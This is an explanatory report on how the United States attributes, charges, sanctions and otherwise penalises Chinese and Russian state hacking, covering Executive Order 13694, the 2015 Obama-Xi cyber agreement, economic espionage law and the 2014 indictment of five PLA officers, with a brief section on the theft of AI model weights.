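# What the United States has made states pay for hacking its government and its companies

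## State hacking, espionage and the ways to make it costly

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into American companies and stealing their secrets. In 2015 the Obama administration chose not to say publicly who had stolen the government's personnel and security-clearance files, although its officials had little doubt that it was China. In April 2021 the Biden administration imposed sanctions on Russia over SolarWinds, a spying campaign that reached federal agencies and private firms through a software supplier.

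Each of these was a state intrusion, meaning that a government's own hackers, or people working for it, entered computer systems without authorisation. The purposes differ. Political espionage, also called traditional espionage, is spying to learn what another government knows, plans or can do, and the United States does a great deal of it. Commercial espionage is stealing a company's secrets to give other companies an advantage, which the United States says states must not do. American law also makes it a crime, called economic espionage, to steal trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

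Spying over a network is cheap and safe for the spy. *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022), a study of intrusions into US government networks for the research organisation RAND, contrasts it with older methods, which required a spy to photograph documents or cultivate somebody who could. A hacker never has to enter the United States, and often works under the protection of the government at home. An official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A Russian Intel Unit's Journey from Hit Squad to Geek Squad* said that it has become very difficult for Russian military intelligence to place officers abroad and hide what they do, but not to spy from a desk in Moscow.

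### Who does the hacking for China and Russia

China's state hackers work mainly for its armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and its civilian intelligence service (the Ministry of State Security, or MSS). The officers the United States charged in 2014 belonged to Unit 61398 of the PLA's Third Department, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. In late 2015 the PLA began to gather its scattered cyber units into a Strategic Support Force. In April 2024 it dissolved that force and put a Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight*. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025) describes five regional reconnaissance bases and an operations base that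 oversees offensive work, and links the operations base to a marked gain in the PLA's technical skill and discipline over ten years.

China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) uses the same hackers for different purposes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*, the group APT31 helped the ministry repress critics abroad, conduct economic espionage and gather foreign intelligence. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"; security companies number the groups they track.) To determine what kind of espionage a break-in was, investigators therefore have to look at what the hackers took and who received it, as well as who they were.

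Much of the Chinese work goes to contractor hackers, private firms or individuals who are paid to hack for a state's intelligence service or military. The best-documented firm is i-Soon, whose staff American prosecutors charged in March 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* alleges that i-Soon sometimes broke into systems at the request of the MSS or the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and at other times broke in on its own initiative and then offered the data for sale to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. It allegedly charged them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it opened. Using contractors obscures the government's part in the hacking. It also widens the damage, because a contractor looking for data to sell will break into systems that no ministry asked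 about.

i-Soon has plenty of company. In August 2025 the NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, joined agencies from twelve other countries in naming three more Chinese firms that supply cyber products and services to the MSS and the PLA. Britain's cybersecurity agency, in the NCSC's *UK allies expose China tech companies enabling cyber campaign*, placed the three in a wider market of security companies, data brokers and hackers for hire.

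Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), its main civilian agency for spying abroad, ran the SolarWinds campaign. Its hackers try to enter networks and stay there unnoticed. The military intelligence agency, the GRU, is far less discreet. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Cyber Units* (2022) reports that the US government holds the GRU's Unit 26165 responsible for hacking Democratic Party organisations during the 2016 election, and Unit 74455 for releasing the stolen emails. Members of Unit 74455 also face American charges over NotPetya, malware that hit Ukraine in 2017 and then spread around the world. The UK government's *GRU cyber and hybrid threat operations* adds a third unit, 29155, and leaves open whether it coordinates with the other two. Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, also hacks foreign targets. The agencies compete and sometimes hack the same victim,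 which makes it harder to tell them apart.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) lists 44 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the US government has attributed to states. Fifteen are Chinese and twelve Russian; Iran and North Korea account for the rest. The list attributes six of the Chinese campaigns to the MSS and two to the PLA, and four of the Russian campaigns to the GRU, four to the FSB and two to the SVR. It names no service for the others. It includes only campaigns that Washington chose to announce with supporting evidence, and it omits the theft of the personnel files.

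### Ways of imposing a cost

Hodgson and colleagues sort the responses available to governments into economic, diplomatic, intelligence, law enforcement and military measures. They warn against assuming that a cyber intrusion calls for a cyber response. Six measures matter most here, and they affect different people.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion, and public attribution means officially announcing it. Investigators compare the malware, methods and servers with what they know of earlier cases, add evidence about motive, and assign a level of confidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, high confidence means that investigators see no viable alternative, moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible, and low confidence means that there are significant gaps. Public attribution embarrasses the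 state. It also harms the hacking service if the announcement includes technical details, because defenders can then recognise the service's tools and shut it out.

Naming a culprit can also harm the accuser. In a Washington Post article that SBS carried as *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game* (2015), American officials said that making a public case over the personnel files might expose the United States' own spying capabilities, and that they saw too little benefit to justify the risk.

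Criminal charges affect the individual hacker. An American indictment names the person and makes travel risky, because a country friendly to the United States may arrest and extradite the accused. American prosecutors can't reach hackers who stay in their own country. The i-Soon defendants, for example, were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

A sanctions designation puts a named person or body on a US list, which freezes any assets under American jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with them. This may badly hurt a technology firm with foreign customers but hardly affect an intelligence officer with no money abroad. Sanctions can also target the state directly. According to the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), the April 2021 measures designated six technology companies that supported Russian intelligence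 and barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued Russian government bonds from the issuer. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2021) presented the package partly as a limit on Russia's ability to finance its activities.

Expelling diplomats hurts an intelligence service by removing officers who work under embassy cover. The United States expelled ten Russian diplomats in 2021. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies expelled more than 750. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Foreign Intelligence Services* (2025) reports that this hampered some Russian spying until the services turned to proxies and organised crime groups. Hackers in Moscow don't need an embassy, so expulsions penalise network spying indirectly, by depriving the same service of officers abroad.

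In a court-ordered seizure, the authorities use a US court's warrant to take control of domains or servers used for hacking. This disrupts the hackers or their firm immediately, without anyone having to arrest them. They can usually rent new servers, so they mostly lose time and effort.

Covert retaliation means secret action against the state or service responsible, such as breaking into its systems or disabling them. One option in 2015 was to corrupt or destroy China's copy of the personnel data, but the administration appears not to have done so. Secrecy limits what such action can achieve. A senior official told reporters that summer that the government needed to be more public about its responses, partly for deterrence, according to The Washington Times (2015). Secrecy also means the public record cannot rule out a hidden penalty in cases where none is visible.

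Ministers and intelligence chiefs order the hacking or pay for it, but an indictment or a seizure often falls on an employee or a contractor several levels below them. Such a penalty affects the state only indirectly, for instance if skilled people become reluctant to do the work or demand more money for it.

### When punishment deters

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by making its expected penalty exceed its expected gain, while deterrence by denial does so by making the act unlikely to succeed. Against hacking, denial mostly means better security. Either can be useful without stopping all spying. Hodgson and colleagues would count it as an improvement if a rival hacked less often, chose less sensitive targets or refrained from destructive methods.

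A simple condition captures both kinds of deterrence. A state that weighs costs against gains will hold back when

*p* × *S* + *c* > *q* × *G*

Here *p* is the chance that a penalty follows the operation, *S* is the size of that penalty, and *c* is the cost of the operation. The chance that the operation succeeds is *q*, and *G* is what the state gains if it does. *S*, *c* and *G* have to be in the same units, and all five quantities are the attacking state's own estimates, which may be wrong. *S* measures the penalty as the state's leaders feel it, so it may be close to zero for a ten-year American prison sentence, even though that is a large penalty for the hacker.

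As an invented example, suppose the gain is worth 100, the chance of success is one half and the operation costs 2. The expected gain is then 50, so the expected penalty, *p* × *S*, has to exceed 48 to deter the attacker. The penalty itself has to exceed 60 if the attacker thinks there is an 80 percent chance of being punished, and 480 if the attacker thinks the chance is 10 percent. If better defences cut the chance of success to one tenth, the penalty needed at a 10 percent chance of punishment drops from 480 to 80. Below a 2 percent chance of success, the operation is not worth carrying out even if nobody punishes it.

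For state hacking, three of the five quantities tend to favour the attacker. The operation is cheap, as i-Soon's price list suggests, and the gain is large. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) expects in its annual threat assessment that hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea will almost certainly continue, because of the "unmatched intelligence collection value" and the money they get from hacking. The chance of a penalty has also often been low.

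That chance is the product of two others, the chance that the United States identifies the state responsible and the chance that it then acts. In the case of the personnel files, officials were privately sure of the culprit and still imposed no open penalty, so better forensics would not have changed the outcome, even though people often see attribution as the main difficulty. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, said at the time in the article SBS carried that the United States was in effect telling rivals they could spy through networks on a far greater scale than in the Cold War, with fewer consequences.

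A penalty also has to depend on the act, because a state gains nothing by leaving American networks alone if the United States would have imposed the same sanctions anyway. The April 2021 measures are a harder case because the White House presented them as an answer to election interference and the occupation of Crimea as well as to SolarWinds. Other states also have to be able to see what the penalty is for. One official suggested in 2015 that the United States could sanction China without mentioning the personnel files and then explain privately that they were part of the reason. China would have understood, but Russia would have had no reason to revise its own estimate of *p*.

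### Model weights and why a stolen copy stays stolen

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to run. State-held weights are those kept on systems that a government runs, whether the government or a company owns the weights. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing power. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Defenders are helped by the size of a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes, so copying them out is easier to notice than copying a few documents. The weights can also be kept on a small number of guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic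 Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

Once someone has stolen a copy of the weights, nobody can get it back in any useful sense. The thief can duplicate the file in minutes or hours and store it on machines with no connection to the internet. Even if the thief's government handed over a disk, or American hackers wiped a server, nobody could show that no other copy existed. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The loss shrinks only as newer models overtake the stolen one. In terms of the condition above, the attacker secures *G* at the moment of copying and no later penalty takes it away, so a threat of punishment protects the weights only if it deters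 the theft.

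## The American line between spying on governments and stealing from companies

American officials hold other states to a rule that permits political espionage and forbids commercial espionage. President Obama explained it to a group of chief executives on 16 September 2015. He distinguished trying to find out what a rival government is thinking, which he acknowledged the United States also does, from stealing American firms' intellectual property (Fortune, 2015). He said that when a government or its proxies steal proprietary information from companies, it is "an act of aggression that has to stop" (The Diplomat, *Obama*, 2015).

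The rule depends more on what a state does with information than on where it got it. A spy agency may break into a foreign oil company to learn whether that company's government is about to cut exports, but it may not give the company's drilling data to an oil company at home.

### The rule in American intelligence directives

Obama put the rule into a presidential directive, PPD-28, in January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began disclosing the agency's surveillance programmes. PPD-28, the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), covers signals intelligence, which includes intercepting communications and collecting data from networks. Section 1(c) lets American agencies collect a foreign company's trade secrets or private commercial information only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners.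 They may not collect it to give American companies or business sectors a competitive advantage. Section 2 repeats that ban for data collected in bulk.

A footnote narrows the ban. Some economic purposes do not count as competitive advantage, including identifying trade or sanctions violations and "government influence or direction." An American agency may therefore read a foreign manufacturer's messages to find out whether it is evading sanctions or taking orders from its government, and an American competitor may well gain as a result. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, had made a similar distinction in September 2013, when he said that American agencies collected economic and financial intelligence but did not steal foreign companies' trade secrets for American companies.

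President Biden replaced much of the directive in October 2022. The White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) explains that Executive Order 14086 had superseded the directive's safeguards for personal information. The order, available on govinfo, repeats in almost the same words the directive's ban on collecting trade secrets to help American companies.

### What Executive Order 13694 allowed the Treasury to punish

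Executive Order 13694, which Obama signed on 1 April 2015, backed part of the rule with the threat of sanctions. It declares a national emergency over foreign hacking and sets out whom the Treasury may sanction. The Treasury secretary decides after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state (Federal Register, 2015), and doesn't need an indictment or a conviction.

To designate a person or organisation for hacking, the secretary had to find that they were responsible for it, complicit in it or engaged in it, and that it came from, or was directed by people in, a foreign country. The hacking also had to pose a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. Finally, it had to have one of these purposes or effects:

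- (A) harming a computer or network that supports an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector, such as energy or finance, or significantly compromising the services that the computer or network provides;
- (B) significantly compromising the services of such an organisation;
- (C) significantly disrupting the availability of a computer or network;
- (D) a significant theft of money or other economic resources, or of financial information, personal identifiers or trade secrets, if it was for "commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain."

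Clauses (A) to (C) deal with damage and disruption. Government facilities are an official critical infrastructure sector, so hackers who shut down an agency's computers might have qualified, but those who only copied its files would not have, because the agency would have kept working.

Clause (D) covers theft, but its closing words exclude ordinary spying. The government's personnel files, for example, contain many personal identifiers, but an intelligence service that copies them to find possible recruits or spot American spies is not seeking commercial advantage or private gain. When the White House explained the clause, it gave the example of stealing large quantities of credit card information, trade secrets or sensitive information. Contractor hackers complicate this reading. A firm that steals an agency's personnel records and sells them to a ministry makes a private financial gain,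 so the Treasury could arguably have designated the firm even though its customer wanted the records only for intelligence.

The order also let the Treasury designate anyone outside the United States who knowingly received or used stolen trade secrets for commercial advantage or private gain, if the theft posed a significant threat. The Treasury did not have to show such a motive if the recipient was a commercial entity. Chinese companies had most reason to fear this provision, because they could lose access to American customers and banks without having hacked anyone. Other clauses covered people who gave material support, entities that a designated person owned or controlled, and failed attempts. Section 4 barred all these people from entering the United States, and section 7 allowed the Treasury to act without warning, since targets could otherwise move their money first.

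When he signed the order, Obama described it as a new authority, alongside diplomacy, trade policy and law enforcement, against "the most serious malicious cyber threats that we face" (White House, 2015).

### How the order reads now

Obama amended the order in December 2016 to cover interference with elections. The amended text in the Federal Register (2017) kept the wording about receiving stolen trade secrets for commercial advantage or private gain.

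Biden changed far more on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, when Section 9 of his Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025) rewrote the whole list. The theft clause now covers intellectual property and confidential business information as well as trade secrets, though it still requires a motive of commercial advantage or private gain. A separate clause covers ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to extort money. Clause (iii)(B) is the important addition for spying on the government. Under it, the Treasury may designate anyone responsible for gaining or attempting to gain unauthorised access to a computer belonging to "the United States," an American, or an ally or partner. The access must pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, but it needs no commercial motive.

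In his message to Congress, Biden (2025) attributed the new criteria to the growing threats of "unauthorized access to critical infrastructure," ransomware, intrusions and sanctions evasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* describes the new criteria as removing the requirement that an event be "significant." Most of them do, but clause (iii)(B) keeps the word. The Treasury would have little trouble finding a significant threat in the theft of security-clearance files, but might struggle to find one in a break-in that yielded only trivial agency records.

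Another new clause allows the Treasury to designate leaders and officials of any body that has engaged in the listed activities. On its face, it lets the Treasury sanction the head of an intelligence service for the service's hacking without first designating the service.

President Trump left nearly all of this in place. His Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 replaced "any person" with "any foreign person" in two places (Federal Register, 2025). The administration said the change would prevent "misuse against domestic political opponents" and make clear that the sanctions do not apply to election-related activities, Defense One (2025) reported. However, the clause on election interference remains in the text and still applies to foreigners. The Federal Register's editors listed no later amendment as of August 2026. Trump also extended the underlying national emergency beyond 1 April 2026,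 in a notice dated 24 March (Federal Register, 2026), and informed Congress the same day (Trump, 2026).

Since January 2025, the Treasury has been able to use this order against foreign hackers who break into a federal agency purely to spy. Officials still distinguish between political and commercial espionage when choosing what to punish, but the order no longer requires them to.

### Economic espionage and the crimes that protect government systems

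The criminal law never contained such a gap. Congress made economic espionage a crime in 1996, in section 1831 of Title 18 of the US Code. To convict someone who has stolen a secret, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that:

- the defendant knowingly stole or copied the information without authorisation, or received it knowing that somebody had stolen it;
- the information was a trade secret, which means that its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and that it has economic value because others do not know it;
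- the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one, or knew that it would.

An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. An organisation faces a fine of up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. Prosecutors can also charge an attempt or a conspiracy.

Prosecutors often find the benefit to a foreign government hardest to prove, because they may need evidence from inside that government or from American intelligence. Without such evidence, they can charge ordinary trade secret theft under section 1832, which requires no foreign government involvement. They must still prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum prison term is ten years.

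Section 1831 is broader than the rule American officials propose to other governments, because the benefit does not have to be commercial. The House committee that reported the bill expected courts to count strategic or tactical benefits. A Chinese officer who steals an engine design from an American manufacturer and gives it only to the Chinese air force has committed economic espionage under American law, even though he has given no company an advantage.

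Most of what an agency holds, such as diplomatic cables or personnel files, is not a trade secret, so section 1831 seldom protects it. A company's trade secret can keep its protection when an agency stores a copy, as long as the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Other laws protect government information. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to break into an agency's non-public computers and to obtain information from any federal department or agency without authorisation. A separate offence covers hackers who obtain classified defence or foreign-relations information and pass it on or keep it, and carries up to ten years in prison for a first conviction. The Espionage Act of 1917 also punishes people who gather national defence information to help a foreign country, or deliver it to one. The maximum penalty for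 delivery is life in prison, or death in some cases.

The table compares these laws with the old and new versions of the sanctions order.

| Law or order | Motive or knowledge that officials must establish | Copying an agency's files purely to spy |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13694, 2015 text, theft clause | Commercial or competitive advantage, or private financial gain | Generally not covered |
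| Executive Order 13694, current text, access clause | No commercial motive, but a significant threat | Covered |
| Economic espionage, section 1831 | Intention or knowledge that a foreign government will benefit | Covered only if the files contain trade secrets |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No commercial motive | Covered |
| Espionage Act | Intention, or reason to believe, that the information will harm the United States or help a foreign country | Covered if the files contain national defence information |

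American prosecutors could therefore charge a foreign officer with breaking into a federal agency, provided they could identify the officer and were willing to use the evidence. Holding back is a choice by them or their superiors, and one reason for it is that American spies do the same work. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised American intelligence activity, but that exemption does not protect American spies in foreign courts. A government whose officers face American charges for political espionage could bring matching charges against NSA employees.

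### The sanctions threat and the promise of September 2015

The Obama administration spent about five years trying to get China to accept its rule. Brookings' *Will the United States impose cyber sanctions on China?* traces the steps. American officials first raised the thefts in private, and China denied them. In the spring of 2013 the national security adviser and the defence secretary publicly named China, and that June Xi Jinping promised Obama in California to resolve the matter "in a pragmatic way." After the United States charged the five military officers in 2014, China suspended the two countries' cyber talks. The sanctions order followed in 2015.

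Xi was due in Washington that September. On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing possible sanctions against Chinese state-owned enterprises and individuals who had benefited from stolen trade secrets. Pacific Forum (2016) concluded that officials had timed the leak to force action before the visit. It also reported that Susan Rice, the national security adviser, had apparently delivered a warning in Beijing in late August. In line with the American rule, the proposed sanctions left out the breach of the government's personnel records because officials regarded it as traditional intelligence gathering, according to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015).

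The threat was not entirely convincing. American officials told Reuters (in a story carried by the Lincoln Daily News) that sanctions before the trip were possible but unlikely because they would strain the visit. The Harvard law professor Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, criticised the administration for deliberating in public.

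The threat was enough to bring a senior negotiator to Washington, though. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's domestic security services, for talks from 9 to 12 September, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). Fortune (2015), citing anonymous officials' accounts in other outlets, reported that the two sides reached "substantial agreement" in an all-night meeting and that the administration then shelved the sanctions to avoid overshadowing Xi's visit. Obama still told the chief executives on 16 September that the United States was prepared to take "countervailing actions in order to get their attention." The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat "seemed to have worked." The timing supports that view, although Xi also wanted a successful state visit and might have offered something for that reason alone.

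The two presidents announced the result on 25 September. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* reports that they issued no joint statement and that each government published its own account. In the American account, the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government "will conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential company data, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors."

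Each part of that wording limits the promise. It covers only hacking, not a bribed employee who walks out with a company's blueprints. It covers only what a government does or knowingly supports, which leaves room to blame private hackers. Obama accepted that Xi could not answer for the conduct of 1.3 billion people. Most importantly, it covers only theft intended for commercial benefit. Neither country promised not to hack the other's government agencies, or not to hack its companies for secrets wanted by armed forces or intelligence services.

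The two presidents described the promise differently. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama spoke of theft "for commercial advantage." Xi, through an interpreter, said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties," and did not mention motive. Taken literally, Xi's version is broader, since it would also forbid stealing a weapon design for an army, but it may only have been shorthand. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* also omits the commercial motive.

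The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue. They provided for no inspections and agreed on no penalty for a breach, so any penalty would still have to come from the United States. Obama said at the news conference that he had told Xi he would use sanctions and other tools "either retrospectively or prospectively," so earlier thefts could still bring sanctions. He added that the sanctions were generally aimed at individuals and entities, not governments. The Associated Press' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015) quoted him as saying, "The question now is: Are words followed by action?" Analysts still disagree about how far China kept its word.

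### Objections to the American rule

Critics doubt that other states recognise the line. In 2015 China's officials denied doing any hacking and, in the words of the embassy's spokesman to Reuters, opposed "all forms of cyber attacks," without separating acceptable kinds from unacceptable ones. A government that sees economic growth as a matter of national security may not see why stealing a turbine design is worse than stealing a negotiating position. The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and Russia, did endorse the ban in November 2015 in almost the same words as the Obama-Xi promise, but endorsing a principle is easy, so this is weak evidence that they believe in it. To be deterred, states must know which acts the United States will punish, but they don't have to agree with the rule. By late 2015 China's leaders could hardly have misunderstood which acts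 those were. The lack of real agreement matters more after a penalty, because a state that considers the rule illegitimate is more likely to retaliate than to change its conduct.

The rule also suits the United States. Its companies had more valuable secrets to lose than most, and its agencies were exceptionally good at the political spying that the rule allows. China-US Focus noted at the time that technology had long given the United States an economic edge and that China was rapidly catching up. That self-interest explains why Washington promotes the rule, but it doesn't make the rule wrong. Spying on governments can reassure a state that a rival is not preparing an attack, whereas commercial theft takes the return on research from the company that paid for it. The rule will also protect Chinese companies as they develop more technology worth stealing. But other countries have little reason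 to trust that the United States follows the rule, because PPD-28 and its successor are orders that a president can change, and outsiders cannot check whether American agencies obey them. Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Those operations may have served only national security, as American officials maintained, but Brazil and China could not verify this.

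The distinction is harder to apply where the state and industry are close. Many large Chinese companies belong to the state, and some build both civilian and military products. If Chinese hackers steal the design of a jet engine, the air force may use it first, followed by a state-owned aircraft maker. China can say that it wanted the design for defence, and the United States must then prove a commercial motive, though the motives may have been mixed from the start. Investigators can look at which company received the design and whether it asked for it, but that evidence often has to come from the victims. Obama complained to the chief executives that companies with problems in China asked Washington to "leave our names out of it," and said that the Chinese would stonewall unless his officials could present facts and evidence, according to the White House transcript (2015).

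Mixed motives are easier to deal with under American law than under the 2015 promise. A prosecutor who charges economic espionage has to show a benefit to the foreign government, but doesn't have to consider whether a company also gained. Under the current sanctions order, the Treasury can impose sanctions for the break-in itself if the threat is significant enough. Mixed motives are mainly a problem for diplomats, who have to persuade China that it broke a promise about commercial intent when the hackers may have served both an army and a company.

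## Criminal charges and court-ordered seizures

American prosecutors have been able to charge hackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act since 1986, but they first publicly accused a foreign state's hackers in May 2014. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, counted at least 24 cases, against 93 foreign nationals, over hacking or online influence operations with a known or likely link to a state. The authorities had arrested only 6 percent of the accused.

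An indictment is an odd way to punish a foreign government, because it takes prosecutors a great deal of work and the defendant usually stays abroad, out of reach of arrest. The Justice Department also uses court-ordered seizures, which take less preparation.

### How prosecutors charge a state's hacker

A case usually starts with the victim, because FBI agents need server logs, copies of the malware and the emails that delivered it before anybody deletes them. When prosecutors charged a Chinese man in 2019 over the theft of data from the health insurer Anthem, the FBI said that Anthem's speed in reporting the intrusion was a key factor in identifying those responsible, according to the Justice Department's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions*.

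Many companies are less forthcoming. Customers may sue a firm that admits to a breach, and a firm with business in China may fear retaliation there. Prosecutors can reduce a victim's exposure by withholding its name, as in the Anthem indictment, which refers to three other companies only as Victim Business 1, 2 and 3. A charge of trade secret theft exposes the victim more, because prosecutors usually need the company's employees to testify that the information was secret and valuable.

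Other companies press for charges. Hinck and Maurer note that a firm can often avoid hard questions about its security by disclosing that a foreign state was behind a breach. They attribute the indictment of a group of Iranian hackers in March 2016 largely to demands from big American banks, whose websites the hackers had flooded with traffic.

Investigators then have to connect the intrusion to a person, because an indictment requires a defendant. For most foreign-policy purposes, it is enough to know which state was responsible. The FBI, for example, blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures without naming anyone. Investigators often identify a defendant through the accounts that hackers set up for their work. In the Anthem case, prosecutors alleged that the defendant, Fujie Wang, controlled two domain names. One was associated with a backdoor (a hidden way into a system)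 at one of the unnamed companies, and the other with a server that someone had used to create an email account for attacking another of them.

Some of the best evidence may come from American spies, but prosecutors often can't use it, because a court may not admit it or because it may reveal how the United States obtained it. The intelligence agencies have to agree to release anything secret that the case depends on. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, but the defence must still be able to contest the evidence. Prosecutors prefer to prove the same fact another way, for instance with records that an American email provider hands over under a warrant. To charge economic espionage, they also need approval from the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division.

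Prosecutors next present the case to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, who hear only the government's side. At least 12 must find probable cause to believe that the defendant committed the crime. That is a fairly low standard, but prosecutors must also be ready to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt at a public trial. Hinck and Maurer point out that policymakers usually require less proof than this before they act on national security, and that the evidence may not be available when charges would be most useful.

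After a grand jury votes to indict, a judge may seal the indictment, which keeps it secret. The suspect may then travel without knowing that he could be arrested. But a sealed indictment puts no public pressure on the suspect's government, so officials have to choose between improving the chance of an arrest and making a public accusation. If they think an arrest is unlikely, they ask the court to unseal the charges, and the Justice Department usually holds a press conference.

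Chinese law and Russia's constitution forbid the extradition of each country's own citizens. The United States can therefore have a suspect arrested only after they travel abroad, and a foreign court then has to approve the extradition.

### The indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014

A grand jury in western Pennsylvania, where several of the victims were based, indicted the five officers of PLA Unit 61398. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the hacking took place between 2006 and 2014. Three of the officers, Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang and Wen Xinyu, allegedly broke into American networks or tried to. The other two, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui, allegedly supported them, for instance by managing the domain accounts the three used.

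The victims were five companies and a trade union, and nearly all of them were doing business with Chinese companies or fighting them over trade:

- Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company in 2010, when Sun allegedly stole designs for the pipes inside the plants and the supports that held them. He also allegedly took emails in which senior managers discussed the relationship with that company.
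- SolarWorld, a maker of solar panels, lost thousands of files in 2012, at about the time that the Commerce Department found Chinese manufacturers were selling solar products in the United States below fair value. The files covered its cash flow, its production costs and its lawyers' advice on the trade dispute.
- U.S. Steel was in trade cases against Chinese steelmakers in 2010. Sun allegedly sent its employees spearphishing emails, which trick particular people into opening a harmful link or file. Three days later, Wang allegedly stole a list of the company's computers and looked for vulnerable ones.
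- Allegheny Technologies, another metals company, lost the network credentials of almost every employee in April 2012, when it was both a partner and a rival of a Chinese state-owned company.
- The United Steelworkers union lost emails in 2012 about its strategy in trade disputes with China.
- Alcoa, an aluminium producer, lost thousands of emails and attachments in 2008, some about a deal with a Chinese state-owned company that it had announced that February.

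The most direct evidence that the hacking served Chinese companies concerned Huang. Prosecutors alleged that his unit assigned him to do programming for one of the state-owned companies, a steelmaker, including a secret database of "intelligence" on the iron and steel industries. The army would have had little reason to give him this work if it wanted the information only for defence.

Prosecutors charged all five officers with all 31 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice described the case as economic espionage, but only one count charged that crime.

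| Counts | Offence | Maximum prison term for each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to commit computer fraud | 10 years |
| 2 to 9 | Unauthorised access to obtain information for commercial advantage and private gain | 5 years |
| 10 to 23 | Sending code or commands to damage computers | 10 years |
| 24 to 29 | Aggravated identity theft | 2 years, on top of any other sentence |
| 30 | Economic espionage | 15 years |
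| 31 | Trade secret theft | 10 years |

Twenty-three counts were for computer fraud and six for identity theft. The damage counts are the largest group because "damage" in the law includes impairing the integrity of a system, which planting malware can do, and because prosecutors can charge each transmission separately. Prosecutors also had less to charge under the trade secret laws than the press conference suggested, because much of what the officers took was correspondence about negotiations and lawsuits, which would have been useful to a competitor but hard to present as a trade secret. The maximum terms add up to 227 years for each defendant, but they have little practical effect while the five remain in China.

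Only ten of the 31 counts involved trade secrets, economic espionage or a stated commercial motive. The other 21, for conspiracy, damage and identity theft, would have applied equally to a break-in at a federal agency. American officials chose a case with commercial victims because it suited the rule they were promoting. Holder said in *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges* that the hacking appeared to have no purpose except to help state-owned companies and other Chinese interests.

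China suspended the two countries' cyber talks, summoned the American ambassador and demanded that Washington withdraw the charges. Its foreign ministry said the United States had fabricated the facts. Chinese officials described their country as a victim of American hacking, which was easier to argue after Snowden's disclosures. China did not hand over any of the officers.

### From trade secrets to personal data

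In December 2018 prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of a group known as APT10. Both men worked for a company in Tianjin and allegedly worked with the local bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes two campaigns. In one, from about 2006, the group broke into more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. In the other, from about 2014, it attacked managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems remotely.

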